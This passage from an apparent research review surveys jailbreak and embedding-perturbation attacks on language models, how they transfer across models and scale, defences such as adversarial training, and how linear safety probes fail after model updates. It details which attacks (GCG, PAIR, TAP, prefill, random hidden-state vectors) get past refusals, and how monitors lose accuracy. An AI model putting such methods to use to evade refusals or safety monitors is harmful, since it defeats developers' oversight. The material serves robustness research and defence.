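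Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image behaves like an embedding perturbation. In vision-language models, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts them into inputs for the language model. Each model learns its own projector, so the same image produces very different input vectors for each language model.

### Models with a common ancestor

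If misaligned representations prevent transfer, perturbations should transfer between models with aligned representations. To test this, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved it at several points, producing 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, and many worked as well on the other models as on the one they came from.

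The researchers compared models by feeding them the same 100 texts and measuring the cosine similarity of the resulting hidden states. The similarity was above 0.9 for any two of the related models and below 0.05 for independently trained ones.

A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how closely two models agree on which texts are similar. It ignores rotation and can compare models of different widths. Some pairs of independently trained models scored as high as 0.99, as one would expect if they organised the texts in much the same way but in differently oriented spaces. However, the formula printed in the paper leaves out the centring step, and without it a large component common to all the vectors could push the score close to 1.

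Adversarial images also transferred when the researchers skipped the projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. A perturbation found on a public model may therefore still work on a private fine-tuned version, provided the attacker can submit raw embeddings.

### Translating a vector between models

A vector that fails when copied may work when translated. In the two-dimensional example, multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by Q⁻¹ gives (0.8, −0.6), the best attack on the second network. For real models nobody knows Q, but researchers can estimate a map by running the same texts through both models and fitting

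h_B ≈ M h_A + b,

where h_A and h_B are their hidden states. The matrix M need not be square, so the widths can differ. Adding δ to h_A changes the right-hand side by Mδ, which is the translated vector.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used such a map to carry steering vectors from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B. In one example, a translated vector made the larger model mention dogs in an unrelated passage. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that, in most cases, vectors translated from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects on an 8-billion-parameter model. The map in that paper came from the vectors the models use to score possible next tokens, not from hidden states.

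*VERS* (2026) tested the largest jump in model size. A direction from Qwen3-1.7B shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to one with 235 billion parameters, but the researchers had to tune the direction's strength separately for each model. All three studies tested transfer only between models of the same family.

Sadeghi and Becker translated directions between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Directions used only to detect whether a text was true or positive in tone kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance accuracy. Directions used to steer the model kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' criteria. A translated direction that still detects a property is therefore not always as effective for steering.

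These are steering vectors, not optimised attacks, and a map fitted on ordinary text might not preserve the weakness that an attack exploits. *PRISM* (2026) is closer to a safety setting. It translates directions between tool-using models with a map fitted only on harmless inputs. None of these studies optimised a jailbreak perturbation on one model and then translated it to another.

### Why text suffixes transfer

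The same text can be used on different models without conversion, because each model computes its own vectors from it. In the simple network, an input change that moves φ(x) by v also moves φ̃(x) by Q⁻¹v. Likewise, one suffix could shift the vectors in two chat models in numerically unrelated ways and still make both models less likely to refuse.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for such shifts. They used GCG to generate 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and then tried the suffixes on the other requests. For each combination of suffix and request, they measured the "suffix push", or how far the suffix moved the hidden state against the model's refusal direction. When they analysed each factor separately, a push one standard deviation larger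 multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less, at most roughly doubling the odds.

A large push may be partly a sign of compliance rather than its cause, as with the jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues studied. To test for a causal effect, Ball and colleagues changed GCG to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% when they weighted the push too heavily.

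Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests, not between models. Ball and colleagues tested only one pair of models. Suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B more often than the reverse, and the push again predicted their success. Suffixes from Qwen2.5-3B worked on Llama-3.2-1B too rarely to analyse.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared far more models, 20 from three families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sent each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, and took ten answers per prompt. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's hidden states, and measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. Like CKA, this measure doesn't change when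 the hidden states are rotated.

For very similar models, a prompt's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it worked on the other. Results for dissimilar models varied, though some pairs still agreed closely. Angell and colleagues then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the original. This is stronger evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

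### Pushing a model's representations away from another's

If shared structure lets suffixes transfer, a developer might block them by making a model's representations less like those of other models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model to lower its CKA with an unchanged second model, the anchor, on 30 harmful requests. Other terms in the loss move the representations of harmful requests towards the refusal direction and keep the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. The training includes no adversarial prompts.

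Against 2,000 GCG suffix attacks, 100 from each of 20 source models, the defence cut the success rate on Mistral-7B from 36.6% to 1.1%. The rate on the other four defended models was also 1.1% or less, but even without the defence, transferred suffixes had succeeded on them at most about 6% of the time.

Some of those starting rates are low because the suffixes were weak. The suffixes optimised on Vicuna for this test succeeded on only 5% of requests to Vicuna itself, while a second set, made with different GCG software, succeeded on 86%. For Phi-3, the figures were 1% and 54%.

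The experiments also leave it unclear whether pushing representations apart is what stops the suffixes. Training on Mistral without the CKA term still reduced transfer to zero, although harmful requests remained about twice as similar to the anchor as with it. The term's visible benefit was to limit over-refusal, which rose by 4 percentage points with the term and 32 without it. The rank correlation between CKA and transfer was also inconsistent. It was 0.91 among models of the same family (0.78 with one outlying model included) but −0.34 between families, where more similar models tended to share fewer successful suffixes.

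Wertheizer and colleagues then attacked the defended models directly, with full access to their parameters. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the defence, on 100 requests per attack.

| Attack | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | Phi-3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 → 2 | 76 → 40 | 86 → 54 | 42 → 10 | 54 → 42 |
| AutoDAN | 4 → 0 | 76 → 2 | 48 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 76 → 64 |
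| PAIR | 50 → 0 | 76 → 66 | 54 → 40 | 20 → 18 | 48 → 38 |
| TAP | 50 → 42 | 58 → 58 | 70 → 56 | 14 → 12 | 48 → 48 |
| Embedding perturbation | 68 → 40 | 82 → 40 | 94 → 88 | 90 → 86 | 60 → 52 |

The defence helped most against AutoDAN on Mistral and Vicuna and against PAIR on Llama3. It did little against TAP, which rewords the request. Even with the defence, embedding perturbations succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests.

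### When a transferred attack fails

The defended Vicuna resisted every transferred suffix, but newly optimised suffixes broke it on 54% of requests and embedding perturbations broke it on 88%. A developer who had tested it only with attacks from other models would have concluded that it was safe. That inference is even less reliable for embedding perturbations. In the two-dimensional example, the first network's worst perturbation did not affect the rotated network, but the rotated network was exactly as vulnerable to its own worst perturbation as the first network was to its own.

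A perturbation vector can fail on a second model even if that model has the same weakness. The vector may have the wrong scale or orientation for that model, or the search may have produced a poor perturbation in the first place. To find out whether the second model is more robust, a tester has to optimise a new perturbation on it, which requires access to its parameters.

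## Do findings from small models hold for larger ones?

A developer who has seen CAT work on a 7-billion-parameter model may want to use it on a model ten times the size. They need to know whether the larger model is harder to attack and whether CAT would still beat the alternatives. The ranking of defences can change even when the larger model is more robust with all of them. Suppose attacks succeed on 40% of requests to a small model with defence A and 20% with defence B, but on 10% and 15% for a larger model. The larger model is more robust with either defence, but the better choice is now A instead of B. Most scaling studies measure only how robust each size is, and most of them use text attacks.

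### How much output one embedding controls

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much text an attacker can dictate by perturbing embeddings. The paper tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of them chat models. Fort drew one random string of tokens as the context and another as the target, then ran 300 gradient steps to find a perturbation that made the model produce the target exactly. The paper calls the perturbed vectors "activations", but its main experiments perturb them directly after the embedding layer.

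Let t_max be the target length at which half of the attempts succeed. Fort found that

t_max = κ f a / n.

Here a is the number of tokens whose embeddings the attacker controls, f is the fraction of coordinates they can change in each embedding, and n is the number of different contexts and targets that a single perturbation has to work for. The constant κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate by fully controlling one embedding. It differs between models and is about 128 for Pythia-1.4B. Controlling a quarter of one embedding's coordinates should then let the attacker dictate about 32 tokens, and controlling eight whole embeddings about 1,000.

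| Model | Parameters | Width (coordinates per embedding) | κ | Coordinates needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33M | 768 | 27 | 28 |
| Pythia | 70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia | 160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia | 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |

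For each model, control grew linearly with the number of embeddings perturbed. Fort also concludes that κ grows in proportion to width, which would make the last column constant, but the data fit this relationship less closely. Pythia-2.8B is wider than Pythia-1.4B but has a smaller κ. Pythia-1.4B and the two Phi models have the same width and almost the same number of parameters, yet their κ values differ by a factor of three.

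The number of tokens that one embedding could control fell only slowly with distance from the target. In Pythia-70M, an embedding 100 tokens away controlled as many tokens as one right next to the target, and an embedding 2,000 tokens away still controlled about eight.

### Counting bits

Fort explains these results by comparing the information that the attacker controls with the information they want to determine. As with the soft prompts described earlier, an embedding with d coordinates of p bits each holds dp bits, and a token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂ V. If fixing one bit of output requires χ bits of input, then

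κ = dp / (χ log₂ V).

Pythia-70M has 512-dimensional embeddings with 16 bits per dimension, so dp = 8,192. With log₂ V ≈ 15.6 and a measured κ of 24.2, χ = dp / (κ log₂ V) ≈ 21.7. Among the Pythia models, χ lies between 15 and 25 and shows no consistent trend with size. By this measure, larger models are about as easy to control per bit as small ones, but an attacker has more bits to use in each embedding.

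Counting bits the same way gives an estimate for text attacks. A token carries 15.6 bits, about 1/525 of what an embedding holds in Pythia-70M, so replacing a token should control about 1/525 as much output as changing its embedding. To test this, Fort replaced the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Controlling one output token took about eight replacements. That makes κ about 0.12 for text, or 1/200 of its value for embeddings, so changing tokens was 2.6 times as effective per bit as changing embeddings. Fort thinks this makes sense because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors.

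If the count is right, the gap between embedding attacks and text attacks should widen as models grow. A model with 4,096 coordinates per embedding would have a gap eight times as large as Pythia-70M's. But Fort compared the two kinds of attack only on Pythia-70M.

The law also doesn't help much in predicting how jailbreaks change with scale. Fort put no limit on the perturbation's magnitude, whereas CAT trains against small perturbations. Most jailbreak attacks aim only to make the model start with a few affirmative tokens, and an attacker who controls one embedding of Pythia-70M can already dictate 24 tokens. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation would have more control than a jailbreak needs at every model size in the table, which is consistent with Schwinn and colleagues' unrestricted attack succeeding on every request.

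### Text attacks on larger models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested a much wider range of model sizes, but with text attacks. They turned Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion, into classifiers. Both families did four tasks: detecting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two answers, and picking the less harmful of two answers. The Pythia models also compared two passwords and, in a sixth task, the lengths of two words. The attacks added a suffix to the text, chosen either at random or by GCG or BEAST. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly without the suffix.

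Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length comparison task. Robustness varied less among the Qwen2.5 models, and size helped on some tasks but not others.

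The exception was a test of the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests, in which each larger model was more robust than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat versions' safety training, which the classifiers had not received.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked three of the same chat models and also measured the computation each attack needed. JailBroken, one of their three attacks, wraps the request in a fixed template such as a role-play. The table gives success rates after ten steps and the number of operations, in trillions, needed to succeed on half of the requests.

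| Qwen2.5 chat model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | JailBroken success (%) | GCG computation | JailBroken computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 20 | 8 |
| 3B | 81 | 97 | 98 | 174 | 13 |
| 7B | 73 | 97 | 94 | 400 | 23 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that scale gives strong protection against GCG but little against templates. The success rates support this better than the computation figures do. A single pass through the 7B model takes about 15 times as much computation as one through the 0.5B model, which accounts for most of the 20-fold increase for GCG. The totals also include the computation used by an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads every answer. That amount doesn't depend on the target model, so including it makes the increase for JailBroken smaller. Ten steps is also a very short run for GCG, which took 500 in the tests for *MixAT*.

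In the same study, training made more difference than size. It tested attacks on four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, saved at successive stages of training. JailBroken succeeded on 100% of requests to the base model, 50% after the first stage of fine-tuning, and 90% after the last. Its success rate differed by only five points between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models.

Tests on models larger than these also found little benefit from size alone. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) hid instructions in notices that warn pilots of hazards, and tried them on seven open-weight models with labelled sizes from 8 to 120 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 53% to 64% of the time, depending on the model, with overlapping margins of error. The labelled sizes are not strictly comparable, because some are for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their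 parameters for each token. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, uses about 5 billion per token, fewer than the smallest model tested.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer succeed at similar rates across the sizes of most model families. In one family of reasoning models, the larger ones were less robust. *RIPA* (2026) tested attacks that inject text into the input of robots controlled by a language model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was vulnerable to every variant, while an 8-billion-parameter one resisted the most direct. The study tested only one model per size class, so the difference could be due to training rather than size.

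### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers to resist attack. In each round, they attacked 200 new texts with GCG, added the attacked versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient. But each round took so much more computation that they were less compute-efficient overall. For example, a model ten times as large that needs half as many rounds still takes five times the computation to train.

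Larger models were also more robust to a small change in the attack. After training on adversarial suffixes, they kept most of their robustness when the adversarial string appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, a much larger change, no model of any size resisted it reliably.

Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation doubles the amount the attacker needs. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker's required computation grew proportionally more slowly than the defender's. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a defender who uses four times as much computation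 only doubles the amount the attacker needs. However, the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computation than defending it, though none of the models tested was near that point.

All of this training used text attacks, so the study is better evidence about scale than about embeddings. Howe and colleagues suggest that training on embedding or latent perturbations, which they did not test, might shift the balance towards the defender. A method that needs less compute would not automatically do this. CAT takes far fewer passes than R2D2, but dividing the defender's compute by a constant only moves the line of robustness against compute to the left. The line would become steeper only if each doubling of embedding training added more robustness than a doubling of text training does.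 Nobody has plotted robustness against training compute for CAT or LAT.

### Does the best defence stay the best?

There is much less evidence on whether defences rank the same way at different model sizes, because testing this requires training several defences on several sizes of the same model family. *MixAT* comes closest, with Qwen2.5. Training on paraphrases alone did slightly better than CAT at 14 billion parameters but worse at 32 billion, and combining the two methods beat either alone at both sizes. The reversal may come from one bad training run, since paraphrase training at 32 billion parameters raised AutoDAN's success rate from 17.5% to 55%, and a working defence should not make an attack more successful.

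Easley and Farquhar tested four defences on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and the defences ranked in nearly the same order on both. Circuit breakers, however, helped the smaller model far more. The attack's settings differed between the two models, so size may not explain this difference.

Model family can also matter more than size. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks, including one on embeddings, against 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tuned each attack to each model and discarded settings that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. At all four Qwen3 sizes tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, models with post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) generally gave less harmful answers under attack than base models. The reverse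 was true in the Llama 3 family.

### Hidden states at 70 billion parameters

Researchers have tested latent perturbations on larger models than those used to test embedding perturbations. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the hidden states of chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They added the same vector at every token of the prompt and the answer, except special markers. The vector's length ranged from a quarter of the average length of the hidden states to twice that average. Without a vector, the models refused all 100 harmful requests.

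Across the full set of requests, a single random vector succeeded only 4.6% of the time on Llama3.1-8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then averaged 20 random vectors that had each produced a harmful answer to the same request, and tested the averaged vector on the other 99 requests. It got harmful answers to 50.4% of them from Llama3.1-70B, about twice the rate for random vectors on that model. On Falcon3-7B, the rate rose from 5.7% with random vectors to 63.4% with the averaged one, but on Qwen2.5-32B the averaged vector did worse than random ones.

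The weakness therefore persists at 70 billion parameters. The figures don't show whether it grows or shrinks with model size, because Korznikov and colleagues chose the strength of the vector separately for each model to get the most harmful answers. The 4.6% for Llama3.1-8B can't be compared with the rate for Llama3.1-70B either, because it comes from a milder setting that they picked to preserve the model's general ability.

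Purpose-built steering vectors also affect large models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) combined them with simple jailbreak templates on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the templates' success rate by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used steering as a defence and largely restored honest, attentive answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B under a malicious system prompt.

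### The largest model behind each finding

The table lists the main findings about synthetic perturbations with the largest model in the studies described so far.

| Finding | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| An embedding's control over the output grows with its width | 2.8B | Fort |
| Embedding attacks partly predict which models prompts will break | 8B | Che and colleagues |
| Soft prompts can make a model state facts it never learned | 8B | Chen, Xu and colleagues |
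| Random noise on embeddings gets past safety training | 9B | Dubey and colleagues |
| Optimised embedding perturbations get past safety training | 14B | Wertheizer and colleagues |
| LAT protects against some text attacks | 14B | *MixAT* |
| Soft prompts rarely transfer between unrelated models | 15B | Gupta and colleagues |
| CAT protects well against suffixes and poorly against rewording | 32B | *MixAT* |
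| Random vectors on hidden states weaken refusals | 70B | Korznikov and colleagues |
| A translated steering vector works on a larger model | 235B | *VERS* |

For most of the findings that matter for defence, the largest models tested have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. New work has not gone much beyond this range. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which applies LAT to keep models from leaking information, trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues attacked Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B, but only by fine-tuning them, which left both at least roughly as harmful as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. Their embedding attack had fairly mild effects on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they did not run it on larger ones.

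The cost of training probably isn't what keeps these studies from using larger models. *MixAT* puts the cost of a CAT run at $20 for a 7-billion-parameter model and $113 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Costs rose roughly in proportion to size, so a run on a 70-billion-parameter model might cost about $250. Testing is harder to scale because every text attack requires many passes through the larger model. The cost of testing already limited the *MixAT* tests to 40 requests.

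### Mixture-of-experts, reasoning and closed models

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, and results from ordinary models may not carry over to them. In these models, a component called the router uses each token's hidden state to choose which experts process it. A small perturbation could change that choice and send the token through different parameters, an abrupt change that can't happen in a model without experts. Recent work on the robustness of these models, such as *Misrouter* (2026) and *CertMoE* (2026), studies changes to the text rather than to embeddings.

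The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the table is both a mixture of experts and a reasoning model, and the vector in *VERS* shortened its reasoning. Hidden-state shifts can therefore influence models of this kind, but this vector had nothing to do with refusals. The deadlock attack by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues perturbed the input embeddings of reasoning models, and it also changed how long they reasoned rather than whether they gave harmful answers. Reasoning models write many tokens before answering, which could give them time to recover from a perturbed prompt or give the perturbation more text to influence. Neither experiment tested which of these happens.

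Every model in the table has open weights. Outsiders can't add vectors to the embeddings of Claude, GPT or Gemini through a text interface, so only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can repeat these experiments on their strongest models.

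## Do synthetic embedding shifts resemble the shifts that real text and model updates cause?

Developers often run a separate safety classifier that reads a language model's hidden state for a text and scores how toxic or harmful the text is. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the hidden state by a fixed set of weights. When developers update the language model, its hidden states change but the probe's weights stay the same. Researchers can measure how this affects the probe's scores by running one probe on successive versions of a model, or they can add a synthetic shift to the hidden states of a single version, which takes less work.

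### A toxicity detector under simulated drift

In March 2026, Sahoo and colleagues used synthetic shifts. They took 10,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. Half of the sample was toxic. They trained linear probes on hidden states from two models, Qwen-0.6B, a base model, and Qwen-4B-Instruct, a chat model. They scaled each hidden state to length 1 and shifted the test set in three ways:

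- Gaussian drift adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
- Directional drift adds the same randomly chosen vector, of length σ, for every comment.
- Rotation applies the same random turn of σ × 90 degrees to all the hidden states.

Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC they report. It also shows how far each kind of drift turns a typical hidden state, calculated from their formulas for 896 coordinates.

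| σ | Reported AUC | Gaussian | Directional | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 0.01 | less than 5% lower | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.028 | 0.4975 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 72° | 5.7° | 9° |

The probe's accuracy fell to 51.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 80%. A developer who monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the drop in accuracy.

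Sahoo and colleagues say that σ = 0.02 turns the vector by one degree. This is right for directional drift, but Gaussian drift at the same σ turns it by about 31 degrees. They nevertheless report that all three kinds of drift reduced the AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest σ. The result for directional drift is hard to reconcile with its formula, which adds the same vector to every hidden state. That changes every score by almost the same amount, so the comments should stay in nearly the same order and the AUC should barely change. The code may differ from the written description.

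None of the drift came from a model update. The paper warns in an appendix that the formula "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms", and it lists the size of drift in production as an open question. It still concludes that each update can silently disable existing safety classifiers and that developers must retrain them every time. The experiment shows that a probe fails under certain shifts, but the claim about production also requires evidence that updates cause such shifts. The paper also claims that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text, but it compares a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter chat model, so the difference in size could also explain the result.

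### Why direction matters as well as size

A linear probe computes the score w · z + b from a hidden state z and calls the text toxic if the score is positive. A shift δ changes the score by

w · δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the shift and the weights.

Take w = (30, 40), which has length 50, b = −47.5 and a hidden state z = (0.8, 0.6) of length 1. The score is 24 + 24 − 47.5 = 0.5, so the probe calls the text toxic. Now compare two shifts of length 0.02, or 2% of the length of z:

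- Adding (0.016, −0.012), which is perpendicular to w, changes the score by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The text is still toxic.
- Adding (−0.012, −0.016), which points directly against w, changes the score by −0.36 − 0.64 = −1. The new score is −0.5, and the probe calls the text harmless.

With 896 coordinates, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w, with a typical cos θ of 1/√896 ≈ 0.033. If w still has length 50, a random 2% shift typically changes the score by only 0.03. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02 is about 30 times longer and typically changes the score by σ‖w‖ = 1, as much as the worst possible 2% shift, which is parallel to w.

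The effect of a shift also depends on whether all texts move together. Suppose a probe flags texts that score above 0, and two harmless texts score −1.5 and −0.4 while two toxic ones score 0.5 and 2. If an update adds 0.6 to every score, they become −0.9, 0.2, 1.1 and 2.6. The toxic texts still rank highest, so the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags a harmless text. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.6 fixes this. If each text instead receives its own random change, a harmless text can end up scoring higher than a toxic one, and then no threshold separates the two groups.

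### Fine-tuned and compressed models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on models that had actually been updated. The probes came from the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. The updates included quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory; LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights that are either kept separate or merged into the model; and QLoRA, which does the same to a quantised model. Each case in the table is one combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

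| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Sahoo and colleagues were therefore right that changing a model can break its probes, but the typical damage from fine-tuning was about a tenth of the damage in their simulation. The damage also depended heavily on the task, with probes for personal information losing at least 0.05 in 57% of cases and probes for refusals in 8%. Part of that gap may exist because two of the seven fine-tuning runs trained the model to remove personal information. The 2,520 cases also come from only two models, so they are far from independent.

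Duan then retrained 42 of the damaged probes on the updated models' hidden states and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the models still represented the information. In a separate test, 111 cases needed repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix that mapped the new hidden states back to the old ones. With this matrix, the original probe recovered at least half of its lost AUC, or its AUC rose above 0.70, in every case. One matrix can't reverse independent noise, which changes each text's hidden states in a different random way, so fine-tuning must have moved the hidden states largely in a consistent way.

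### Base models and their released successors

Duan made the updates in that study, whereas *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used models that developers had released. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran them unchanged on two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model).

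The probes kept almost all of their accuracy even though the hidden states moved a long way. The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on the 450 prompts of XSTest, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees. After distillation, the hidden states of individual prompts had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with their old values, or angles of about 16 to 38 degrees.

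The 31 degrees of Gaussian drift at σ = 0.02 falls within that range, but the probe performed near chance in the simulation, while its performance hardly changed on the real models. Real updates can also cause shifts of about one degree, the size Sahoo and colleagues had in mind. Models trained further by reinforcement learning alone had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 to their base models, which corresponds to at most about 1.1 degrees. Tsatsos left these models out of the main experiment because they had changed too little to test anything. The angles are only roughly comparable across the studies, which used different models and processed the hidden states differently.

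Tsatsos gives the same explanation as the worked example, that movement perpendicular to a probe's weights doesn't change its output. If the turn had only tilted the safety direction away from the probe, the probe should have kept a fraction cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but it kept 88% to 98%. Four models are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

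Which token the probe reads may matter too. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes transferred between base models and their final versions with little loss when they read the tokens of a text, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan read only the final token of a chat-formatted prompt. This could explain some of the difference between their results, but neither study tested it.

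### The same ranking with more false alarms

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't measure how often a deployed probe would flag harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while the model changed. They studied 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows six of these updates, including those between successive versions of four model families.

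| Update | False alarms multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, base | 3.2 | 42.0 → 57.0 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, chat | 2.3 | 77.3 → 83.9 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 0.06 | 73.8 → 36.5 | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 1.0 | 74.3 → 69.7 | 0.979 → 0.975 |
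| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, chat | 1.2 | 73.2 → 74.1 | 0.978 → 0.977 |

In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The update from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect, making the probe miss about half of the harmful prompts it had caught before. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Across 18 tests on the 16 updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven.

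The rate moved this much in nine of the ten tests in which the update started from a base model, and in two of the other eight. The prompt format may have caused part of this difference, because all but one of the ten tests that started from a base model belong to the first of the study's two phases, in which Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain text without their usual template. The template's default system text also changed between the Llama chat versions and between the Qwen ones.

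Real updates can therefore cause the silent failures that Sahoo and colleagues warned about, but they do so by moving the scores relative to the threshold while preserving their order. Shire and Kim tested how well shifting and stretching all the harmless prompts' scores by the same amounts would account for the new false-positive rates. Shifting and stretching together predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73% for shifting alone. In the 22 tests where the rate had clearly moved, the figures were 77% and 41%.

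The repair is also much simpler than retraining. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and reset the threshold to flag 1% of them. In the nine tests of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Resetting the threshold does not always restore detection, however. After the reset for the first update in the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% originally.

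### Two fine-tuned models with shifts of similar length

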